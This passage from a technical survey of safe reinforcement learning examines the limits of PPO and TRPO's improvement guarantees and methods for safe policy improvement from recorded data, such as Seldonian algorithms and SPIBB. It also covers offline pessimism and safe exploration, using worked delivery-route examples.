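TRPO still learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, whereas a similar method with a fixed penalty failed to make the hopper or the walker move forward. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". But their learning curves for the robots average five runs, and averaging can hide drops in individual runs.

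### What PPO's clipping leaves of the guarantee

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, simplifies TRPO further. It uses the ratio ρ = π′(a|s)/π(a|s), which is the new probability of a recorded action divided by the old one. For each recorded action, the objective is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where ε is now a setting, often 0.2, and "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of it. If an action has an advantage of 2 and its ratio reaches 1.4, it contributes 2.4 instead of 2.8. Increasing the ratio beyond 1.2 adds nothing to the objective, so that action gives the optimiser no reason to go further.

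*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. But the surrogate can overestimate the true improvement, as in the hill example. The clipped objective is therefore not a lower bound on that improvement, as *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) points out.

Even if clipping kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the average total variation distance could be as high as 0.1, which is 20 times the limit for γ = 0.99. The same range of ratios also allows larger absolute changes in the probabilities of likely actions. A probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, while a probability of 0.5 could rise to 0.6.

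Clipping does not keep the ratios within the clipping range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, note that every ratio starts at 1, so the first step of each update is the same as it would be without clipping. The size of that step depends on the optimiser's settings.

Later steps can push a ratio further outside its intended range, because the policy's parameters affect many actions at once. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) examined a million samples and found that the conditions for this held 25 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the task. Ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, although the intended maximum was 1.2.

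They also proved that the policy can change drastically even when the recorded action's ratio stays in range. Suppose a van takes route B half the time and each of two other routes a quarter of the time, and the recorded action is route B. The new policy could keep route B's probability at one half but reduce another route's to zero. The ratio for route B would still be 1, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite.

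PPO still tends to make small updates, which is useful. In the tuned runs of Engstrom and colleagues, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded PPO's limit, but the average divergence stayed small. Part of this stability comes from the implementation. Details such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. Many implementations also stop an update early if the divergence grows too large, according to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026).

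Textbooks vary in how accurately they describe this. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that clipping is "not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee", while *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says that PPO "prevents overly large policy updates". Murphy writes that methods like PPO "monotonically improve the objective", which is too strong for the standard algorithm. Murphy mentions elsewhere that the guarantee of monotonic improvement can be restored with a modification by Wang and colleagues, which clips according to the divergence and pulls the policy back when it moves too far.

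### Whether the updates improve the policy

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran the most direct test in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. They paused training on simulated robot tasks, moved the policy in the direction of the next update, and measured both the surrogate and the true reward.

Early in training, the surrogate objective and the true reward mostly rose together. Later, with the usual 2,000 or so samples per update, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several hundred times as many samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, but PPO's update direction still led to lower reward, so sampling error alone doesn't explain PPO's failures.

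The agents nevertheless improved over the whole of training. This is good evidence that the methods learn, but not that each update is safe to deploy. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary point could end up with a worse policy than the one before the last update.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that the networks that estimate state values were off by about 50 percent on one task. Advantages are differences between values and are often much smaller than the values, so the theory's assumption of exact advantages is far from true here.

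### Exact advantages and finite data

Small steps do not protect against a wrong estimate. If the true crash rate on route A is 0.08, route B is better. But there is a 52 percent chance that the company sees at most one crash in twenty test trips and concludes that route A is better. Any update based on that estimate makes the policy worse. A trust region limits the loss from one update, but the losses add up if the company keeps updating on the same estimate.

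The trust-region bound has no confidence level, unlike Kakade and Langford's full algorithm and the methods for improving a policy from recorded data. Adding one reduces the improvement that the bound guarantees. *TeamTR* (2026), which studies groups of language models that work together, derives a bound that holds with a stated probability, but this bound subtracts extra terms for sampling error.

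For a single agent with γ = 0.99, advantages of at most 1 and 95 percent confidence, the sampling term alone is about 6 when the update uses 2,000 samples. The largest gain that the trust-region bound can guarantee is about 0.25 in the same units. Reducing the sampling term to that level would take about 1.2 million samples per update.

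## Improving on an existing policy from recorded data

An agent that can keep acting can discover and correct a bad update, but many operators don't have that option. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) mentions software that runs on many separate devices and is slow to patch. It also mentions crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a decision may take years to appear. A bad update could do harm for a long time before anyone noticed. But these operators usually have records of what the current policy did, and they can try to show from the records alone that a new policy is no worse.

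### What counts as a safe improvement

The baseline policy π_b is the one already in use, and it usually generated the records too. An algorithm that turns records into a new policy π achieves safe policy improvement if

Pr( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

J is the true average return and ζ is the margin. The failure probability δ is the largest acceptable chance that unlucky records lead to a policy whose J is more than ζ below the baseline's.

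The practical reason for this definition, according to Simão's *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is that it is hard to persuade decision-makers to adopt a new policy that might perform considerably worse than the old one. An algorithm that always returns the baseline satisfies the definition with ζ = 0, so a useful algorithm must also find improvements when the data support them.

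The definition assumes the baseline is safe and compares only averages. Suppose the delivery company picks route A at random on 10 percent of trips and route B on the rest. This policy averages 7.05 and crashes once in 200 trips. Always taking route A averages 7.5, so it counts as a safe improvement even though it makes crashes ten times as frequent. Always taking route B eliminates crashes but averages 7, so it fails the definition for any margin below 0.05.

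### The price of confidence

Suppose the company now always takes route B and has old records of route A. Switching to route A is better if its crash rate is below 6 percent, and 5 percent of the recorded trips crashed. How many records does the company need to be 95 percent confident that switching is better?

If the true crash rate were 0.06 or more, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of seeing a crash frequency of 0.05 or less in N trips by e^(−2N × 0.01²), which falls to 5 percent at about 15,000 trips. A Chernoff bound is tighter here because crashes are rare. It replaces the exponent with −N times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between crash rates of 0.05 and 0.06, which is 0.00094. About 3,200 trips are then enough, with about 160 crashes among them.

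This many trips are needed mainly because the two routes perform so similarly. If only 3 percent of recorded trips had ended in a crash, the Chernoff bound would require about 310 trips. The baseline also matters, because a company that takes route A on 10 percent of trips has to make 32,000 trips to record 3,200 on that route.

### Reweighting another policy's records

With more than one decision per run, the records rarely contain many runs that look exactly like those of the new policy. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each recorded run the weight

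w = π(a₀|s₀)/π_b(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × …

The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio w, which can be computed without knowing them. The average of w times the return is an unbiased estimate of J(π), as long as the baseline has some chance of taking every action that π might take.

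If the baseline takes route A on 10 percent of trips and the company wants to evaluate a policy of always taking it, each recorded trip on route A has a weight of 10 and each trip on route B has a weight of 0. The weighted returns are 100, −400 and 0. They average 7.5, the correct value, but their standard deviation is 41, compared with 10.9 for trips on route A. Because their range is 500, showing an improvement over 7.05 with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.85 million trips, even if the estimate were exactly 7.5.

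Each step multiplies a run's weight by another factor. Suppose a run has 20 steps, the baseline picks each of two actions half the time, and the new policy always picks a particular one. A recorded run that matches the new policy at every step has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and all other runs have a weight of 0. With 10,000 recorded runs, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them matches, in which case the estimate is 0 regardless of the policy's true value. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data these methods need can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

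In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh reduced the problem with a confidence bound that caps large values. If the returns are never negative, capping the largest weighted returns can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. The smaller range makes the bound easier to compute from limited data.

The importance-weighted bound can still be very loose. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) compared it with the bound from a method that assumes similar states have similar values. As the number of samples grew, that method's relative lower bound rose from −0.13 to 0.85, while the importance-weighted one stayed within 0.01 of zero. According to the paper, a tight importance-weighted bound can take 10 million runs.

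### Separate data for choosing and testing

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh built the bound into a procedure called high-confidence policy improvement:

1. Split the records into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average return.
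4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the required return, such as the baseline's. Otherwise return "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

The split keeps the search from raising the chance that a candidate passes by luck. Suppose the company tests 100 candidates on the same data and none is better than the baseline. If each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4 percent. With a separate test set, the company tests only the candidate it has already chosen, so the chance of passing by luck stays at most 5 percent.

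The algorithm must be able to return no solution, because some data sets are too small to justify any change. But if a company collects a little more data and repeats the test every week, the overall probability of failure can rise above 5 percent unless the company divides the 5 percent among the tests.

In experiments by Laroche and colleagues, this procedure was nearly safe but found smaller improvements than the best alternatives. It worked best with δ = 0.9, which nominally allows failure nine times in ten. It was still nearly safe because its bounds were so conservative.

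### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019 Thomas and colleagues published a more general version in the journal Science. They called it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines one or more functions g that are positive when the algorithm's output behaves in an undesirable way. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr( g(π) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

for each function, with its own δ. The procedure again consists of choosing a candidate, testing it on separate data and returning no solution if it fails. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case in which g is the baseline's return minus the new policy's.

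For safety, it helps that g can measure harm directly. The delivery company could set g to the crash rate minus 0.02. A candidate that takes route A on 30 percent of trips then passes if the company can show that fewer than 6.7 percent of trips on route A crash. If 5 percent of recorded trips crashed, showing this takes about 1,200 recorded trips. At that crash rate, a candidate that takes route A on 40 percent of trips is exactly at the limit, so a valid test would pass it at most about one time in twenty, however much data the company had.

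One of the 2019 experiments predicted the grades of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university from their entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within a chosen limit, but lost some accuracy.

In the reinforcement learning experiment, the algorithm adjusted the settings of a formula that calculates how much insulin a patient with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. The new settings were not allowed to make low blood sugar more common. In simulations, a standard method that only penalised low blood sugar in the reward sometimes made it more common. The Seldonian method did so less than 5 percent of the time, the chosen limit.

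These examples show well how to separate the goal from the limits, but the diabetes patients were simulated. The guarantee also holds only if the records represent future conditions and the user can estimate g from them. Thomas and colleagues call versions "quasi-Seldonian" if they rely on approximations, such as treating an average as normally distributed. Those versions need less data, but their stated failure probability is only approximate.

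### Comparing both policies under the same model

The company can also use its records to build a set of plausible models, as in a robust MDP. A simple test accepts the new policy if its worst-case return is higher than the baseline's best-case return. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow) shows that this test is too strict because it evaluates the two policies under different models.

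Suppose a driver loads a van and then takes route A, where the crash rate is between 0.03 and 0.10. The trip is worth 4 to 7.5 with the current loading procedure and 5 to 8.5 with a better one, which adds exactly 1 at every crash rate. The simple test rejects the change because it compares the better procedure's lowest value, 5, with the current procedure's highest, 7.5. The baseline would also fail this test against itself, because 4 is less than 7.5.

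Petrik and colleagues instead solve

maximise over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of [ J(π, P) − J(π_b, P) ],

where 𝒫 is the set of plausible models. This quantity is the negative of the robust baseline regret. Choosing the baseline gives 0, so the best policy gives at least 0. If the set contains the true model, the best policy is therefore no worse than the baseline.

The solution may have to randomise. In one example, the baseline earns 2 under one model and 1 under the other. One policy earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each beats the baseline under one model but only matches it under the other, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them by coin toss earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, a gain of 0.5 under both models.

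The problem is NP-hard, even when the planner only evaluates a fixed policy and the uncertainty set is rectangular. The returns of both policies depend on the same model, so the planner can't work out the worst case for the new policy separately in each state. The problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP if the company knows exactly what happens when it follows the baseline, because the baseline's return is then a constant.

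Petrik and colleagues use this case as an approximation, assuming no error in the transition probabilities of the baseline's actions. The assumption is often reasonable because most of the records show those actions. It can fail when the new policy leads more often to a state that the baseline rarely visits and where the baseline's action is worse than the few records suggest. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline takes every action some of the time, the approximation ignores all uncertainty.

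### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues proposed a simpler method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. The designer chooses a threshold N∧. If the records contain fewer than N∧ examples of an action in some state, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to whichever action with at least N∧ examples has the highest value in the model estimated from the data.

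Suppose the baseline takes route A on 10 percent of trips, route B on 60 percent and a third route, C, on 30 percent. The company has 1,000 records in those proportions, and route C has the best average. With N∧ = 200, the new policy keeps route A at 10 percent and takes route C on the other 90 percent. With N∧ = 400, only route B has enough records, so the policy doesn't change.

SPIBB keeps taking route A on 10 percent of trips even if several of the recorded trips on that route ended in a crash. A variant allows the new policy to take rarely recorded actions less often than the baseline does, but not more often. The variant has no proof of safety, but in the experiments it was usually safer and better than SPIBB, probably because dropping an action that looks bad is often right even when the estimate is imprecise.

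For the original version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N∧) ln(2SA · 2^S / δ) ) − estimated improvement.

V_max is the largest possible absolute value of a state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated improvement is the gain over the baseline in the estimated model. The square-root term is the L1 error of a transition estimate made from N∧ visits.

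Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 25-cell grid with four moves, a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.95. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of the bound is 128, but no policy can fall more than 0.4 below the baseline because returns are never negative. N∧ would have to be about 33 million to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, before counting any estimated improvement.

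The observed results were far better. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random data sets for each setting and looked at the worst 1 percent of the resulting policies. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe even by this measure and came close to the best policy with plenty of data. Planning as if the estimated model were exact often improved average performance but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from very large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and the planner relied on whatever happened in those.

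This is strong evidence that SPIBB works on such problems, but almost none of that evidence comes from the theorem. Laroche and colleagues could compare thresholds because they knew the true MDP, but a hospital or delivery company can't deploy thousands of policies to find out which threshold is safe.

The benefit also depends on the baseline. Ordinary planning was safe and learned faster when the baseline was only slightly better than random, but only the two SPIBB versions were safe when it was close to optimal. In another test on the grid, the records came from random actions instead of the baseline, and SPIBB was not completely safe with 20 or fewer recorded runs and a threshold of 10 or less.

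### The missing guarantee in Soft-SPIBB

A fixed threshold treats 19 records very differently from 21. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaced it with a budget. If e(s, a) is the estimated error for an action, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

in every state, where the sum runs over the actions. The policy can change a lot where the data are good and only a little where they are poor. The algorithms, known as Soft-SPIBB, did better than SPIBB in experiments, and the paper presented them as provably safe.

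Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof relies on an often false assumption that the average uncertainty one step ahead is at most κ times the current uncertainty, for some κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the assumption holds only if uncertainty grows by at most about 5 percent per step on average.

A fork in the road violates this assumption. Suppose the company has recorded 100 departures from a depot, 50 onto each of two roads. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it is √2 times as large on each road as at the depot. With n equally likely destinations, it grows by a factor of at least √n. Scholl and colleagues also checked a standard benchmark of random MDPs and found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 in which the assumption held everywhere.

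The 2019 paper also contained a theorem that doesn't need this assumption, but it noted that its algorithms meet the theorem's requirements only if they stop after one round of policy iteration. Scholl and colleagues corrected that theorem and added a condition to the algorithm. In every state, the new policy's actions must have at least as high an average value as the baseline's, according to the returns in the records. They call the result Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its value in every state is at most

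εG_max / (1 − γ)

below the baseline's, where G_max is the largest absolute return. The proof uses the performance difference lemma. According to the recorded returns, no change of action looks harmful, and the budget limits the error in this judgement to εG_max per step. Adding up the discounted steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

The proof also assumes that the recorded returns for each state and action are independent. In one long run, returns that start a few steps apart share most of their rewards, so the assumption is hard to satisfy exactly.

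Scholl and colleagues tested the guarantees on Wet Chicken, a problem in which the agent tries to keep a boat close to a waterfall without going over it. The problem has 25 states and five actions, and returns lie between 0 and 80. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 with δ = 0.05, SPIBB needs about 2.07 million visits to a state-action pair before it can change the policy there. Scholl and colleagues give 1.83 million, which is the result for δ = 0.95. Either number is impractically large, so they left SPIBB out of the test.

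The table shows the average return of the worst 1 percent of 10,000 learned policies, with the guaranteed minimum in brackets. The baseline returns 29.5. The variance-based version of the repaired algorithm uses a confidence bound that is tighter when returns vary little. DUIPI, an older method, subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value.

| Method | 5,000 recorded steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
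|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, Hoeffding | 29.6 (21.5) | 30.4 (21.5) | 32.1 (21.5) |
| Repaired, variance-based | 29.6 (21.5) | 30.9 (21.5) | 35.4 (21.5) |
| DUIPI | 29.7 (25.2) | 30.1 (29.5) | 38.0 (37.6) |

No policy fell below its guaranteed minimum in any run, so the bounds were probably looser than necessary. DUIPI has the best results with a million steps, but its guarantee is weaker than it looks because it ignores correlations between estimates and assumes that the values follow a normal distribution.

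### Tighter bounds and more assumptions

Much of the SPIBB bound comes from the term 2^S, which allows for transitions from any state to every other. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. For a delivery, the first question is whether the van arrives on time and, if it doesn't, the next is whether it crashes. The answers contain the same information as the original records, but each question has only two outcomes. The questions appear only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change.

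For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, values of at most 1 and a 90 percent guarantee of losing no more than 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million visits to each state-action pair. The new formula requires 21 million, and a refinement that calculates the uncertainty of each two-outcome estimate more exactly reduces this to about 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers are still infeasible.

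Extra knowledge about the problem can help more. Simão uses cases where each part of the state depends on only a few others, and reports needing orders of magnitude less data. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool records from situations that share the same unknown probability. If several routes cross the same icy bridge, every crossing provides evidence about all of them. They also remove actions whose best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another action. If one route always returns between 3 and 6 and another always returns 7, the first can be removed without any data.

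Each technique reduced the data requirement by a factor of about 100 on some benchmarks. But pooling also lets one wrong estimate affect many decisions. In three of the five test problems, some policies did worse than the baseline, and pooling made these losses more severe. The losses were still within the theoretical margin, but in one problem, a simulated taxi, that margin was about 2,895.

Another assumption is that the company knows the probability of each action under its baseline policy. If human drivers made the decisions, the company has to estimate these probabilities. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), Simão proves improvement guarantees for this case.

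*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses the assumption that the baseline is safe. Its method uses the records to calculate a range for each transition probability, then finds each action's worst-case chance of reaching an unsafe state before a target. If that chance exceeds a threshold, neither the new policy nor the baseline it falls back on may use the action. The designer must specify the unsafe states and know which transitions are possible.

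In a maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1 percent of policies with this restriction did better than the average policy without it, for every amount of data tested. The restriction helped most when data were scarce.

However, the threshold does not limit the total risk of a run, because the calculation assumes the agent will choose the safest actions from the next step on and leaves out risks it has already taken. Suppose a trip has ten legs, and on each leg the van can take a safe road or a shortcut with a 5 percent chance of a crash. Even if the company knows these probabilities exactly, a threshold of 6 percent allows the shortcut on every leg, and a van that always takes it crashes on 40 percent of trips.

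### Pessimism in offline deep learning

Most of these guarantees apply to finite tables of states and actions. When offline learning uses a neural network instead, the network also estimates values for actions that are missing from the records, and some of these estimates are far too high. Q-learning repeatedly selects the highest estimate, so it tends to select these overestimates. An offline agent can't correct them by trying the actions, as an online agent would.

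The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions with little data. One simple version subtracts κ/√n from the reward of an action with n records. The constant κ can be hard to tune. On the grid used by Laroche and colleagues, the method worked well with κ = 0.003 but behaved like ordinary planning at 0.002 or less. At 0.004 or more, the resulting policy stayed in the well-recorded middle of the grid instead of going to the goal.

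Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, doesn't need to count records. It adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the new policy prefers and raises the values of recorded actions. For a single decision and a table of values, the result is

penalised value = estimated value − α ( π(a)/π_b(a) − 1 ),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the company has recorded 18 trips on route B and two on route A, neither of which crashed. The estimated values are 7 and 10. A policy that always takes route A does so ten times as often as the records, so its penalised value is 10 − 9α. This is at or below the true value of 7.5 if α is at least 0.28.

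Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a given policy and a large enough α, the penalised value is a lower bound on the true value with high probability. But the required α depends on the policy. With α = 0.28, the policy with the highest penalised value takes route A on 58 percent of trips. Its penalised value is 8.0, but its true average is 7.3. This policy is closer to the recorded one, so its penalty is smaller and no longer makes up for the crashes missing from the data.

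They also proved a safe improvement theorem, in which the margin ζ grows when the new policy visits states with few records. The theorem covers finite tables, not the neural networks in their experiments. Conservative Q-Learning often did much better than earlier offline methods in those experiments. However, Wienhöft and colleagues note that general offline methods often neglect reliable improvement over a baseline.

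Laroche and colleagues adapted SPIBB itself to neural networks and tested it on a simulated helicopter. Because exact counts are useless when no state ever repeats, they counted similar states, using the distance between states to measure similarity. Ordinary deep Q-learning did considerably worse than the baseline on average. The adapted SPIBB improved the average with thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10 percent of results with thresholds of 8 or more. The method depends on a sensible measure of similarity, which is much harder to define for camera images than for positions and speeds.

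Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, extend the idea to agents that learn a model of the world while they act. Such a model can be badly wrong about places the agent rarely visits, because errors there hardly affect its average accuracy. In one example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where all the true rewards are negative, and an agent that plans with it goes straight there. Their method limits how far each update can change the probability of any action, and trains the model to predict transitions and rewards accurately on the states the agent visits. It matched or exceeded PPO on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. But their proof that every update improves the policy assumes finitely many states and actions, exact advantages, and data from every state. The last two assumptions do not hold for the Atari agents.

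## Avoiding harm while learning

If an agent's data doesn't cover the actions it needs to compare, it has to try some of them, which can cause harm. The Lagrangian methods described earlier, for example, often learn to respect a cost limit only after exceeding it. Preventing harm during learning requires different methods, all of which rely on something the agent or its designer knows in advance.

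### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto illustrate the problem with a small grid. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the squares between them are a cliff. Each move earns a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so one time in ten it picks one of the four directions at random.

They compare two algorithms that differ in how they value the next square. After a move with reward r to square s′, Q-learning shifts its estimate towards

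r + γ max over a of Q(s′, a),

while Sarsa shifts it towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the move the agent actually makes next. Q-learning therefore estimates the values for an agent that will never make another random move, and the best path for that agent runs right along the edge. Sarsa takes the random moves into account and learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

On the edge path, the chance of a random step down is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 on each of ten squares, so the chance of falling on each attempt to cross is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. The agent therefore falls about 29 times for every 100 completed crossings, an average penalty of 29 per crossing. Walking one row higher adds only two moves. As long as the agent keeps exploring, Sarsa's detour loses much less reward than the edge path, and Sarsa does collect more reward than Q-learning during training.

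Sarsa also explores unsafely. It falls many times before it learns the detour, because it has no other way to find out about the cliff. In a table of values, a fall from one square doesn't change the estimate for stepping down from the next square. Sarsa's caution depends on the random moves, so if ε gradually shrinks to zero, both algorithms end up on the edge path. A fall in this grid brings a large penalty, but the agent always gets another try.

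### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Q-learning's convergence proof assumes that the agent keeps updating its estimate for every action in every state. Sutton and Barto add that any method guaranteed to find optimal behaviour in the general case needs the same condition. In the cliff-walking grid, the agent therefore has to keep stepping off the cliff.

This requirement is acceptable only if the agent can recover. An MDP is ergodic if, from any state, some policy eventually reaches any other state with probability 1. The grid is ergodic because a fall returns the agent to the start. If a fall destroyed the agent, the grid would not be ergodic and the usual guarantees would not apply.

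*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some theorems avoid the problem by measuring the agent's performance only against the best it can still do from its current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

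### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent explore only where it can probably return. The agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible models. Someone may recall it at a random time T. An exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy such that

Pr( the agent gets home after the recall ) ≥ p.

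The probability of returning accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the model. A single return policy has to work across all the models the agent considers possible. If only one of two roads leads home and the agent doesn't know which, the fact that a way home exists doesn't make the agent safe.

Planning with the average model would also be a mistake. Suppose a bridge on the way home is either permanently open or permanently closed, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt to cross succeeds half the time, so a van that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, there is a 50 percent chance that it never will.

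Deciding whether a policy exists that is safe at a given level is NP-hard. To prove this, Moldovan and Abbeel build an MDP in which each move works only if some unknown true-or-false statement is true. The agent can get home in at least one possible world only if some combination of truth values satisfies a given logical formula, and finding such a combination is known to be NP-hard.

Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the transition probabilities are uncertain. It first finds the best return policy, which is an ordinary MDP problem, and then the best exploration policy that satisfies the safety constraint, which is a constrained MDP. The condition guarantees safety but also rules out some safe policies. In one test, the algorithm treated a move with a 20 percent chance of stranding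 the agent as if it had a 40 percent chance.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps.

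| Safety level | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck. Caution can therefore make exploration more efficient when traps are common, though the rover with the loosest limit learned by far the most. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the average model, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained one.

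The safety level limits the risk of each plan, not of the whole mission. The algorithm plans again after every step and treats its current position as the new home, so it can accept another 2 percent risk each time. If it did so ten times and the risks were independent, the chance of getting stuck would be about 18 percent. Being able to return also doesn't rule out harm, since a van can usually still drive home after hitting a pedestrian.

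### Does thorough exploration end in disaster?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that the standard goal of exploration is dangerous. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its value approaches the best value achievable from its current position. Past mistakes therefore don't count against it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proved that an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more, meets this definition.

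Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, including the agent's own destruction, such an agent either causes the event or eventually loses any recognisable opportunity to cause it. They assume that the agent never reaches a "heaven", where its value approaches the maximum. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only a finite number of times, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
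2. Imagine a second environment that is identical so far, but where the next try would bring maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that try, so it behaves the same way in both environments.
4. In the second environment, the agent keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. This contradicts the assumption.
5. The agent must therefore try every such sequence infinitely often. If one of them causes a disaster with probability at least 0.05 each time, the chance of avoiding it is below 1 percent after 90 tries and approaches zero.

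The proof is sound, but its premises are very strong. The agent has to allow for every computable environment, including one where the ninety-first jump off a cliff leads to paradise. A designer who can rule out such environments doesn't need the agent to test them. The theorem also sets no deadline, so it doesn't give the probability of a disaster during a van's ten years in service.

The second possible outcome may be harmless too. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself, because they think an advanced agent in the real world would reach that point only after losing much of its ability. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess-playing program. It also doesn't suit a delivery company if the only dangerous road closes permanently.

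An agent can also aim to maximise its expected reward. A Bayesian agent that does this may stop exploring when it expects exploring to lose more reward than it gains. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the second action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is below 1 percent, and another try is worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action. The agent therefore gives up, which seems reasonable even though it may miss the higher reward.

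The theorem is therefore a good argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal in dangerous environments. It doesn't show that all exploration is dangerous, because an agent can be unsure how good an action is and still have good reason to think it harmless. For example, the delivery company can try a new loading procedure in the depot without risking a crash.

### Lyapunov functions

Sutton and Barto suggest that reinforcement learning should borrow from control engineering, as Barto had helped to do earlier in Perkins and Barto (2002), *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In that paper, the designer uses a Lyapunov function L to choose a set of controllers, and the agent learns when to use each one. L is positive at every state outside a target region. If every available action either reaches the target or lowers L by at least Δ, an agent starting from state s reaches the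 target within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. Otherwise L would fall to zero or below outside the target, where it must be positive.

This guarantee holds from the first step for any learning algorithm, even one that acts at random. L also never rises above its starting value on the way to the target, so that value can serve as a safety limit.

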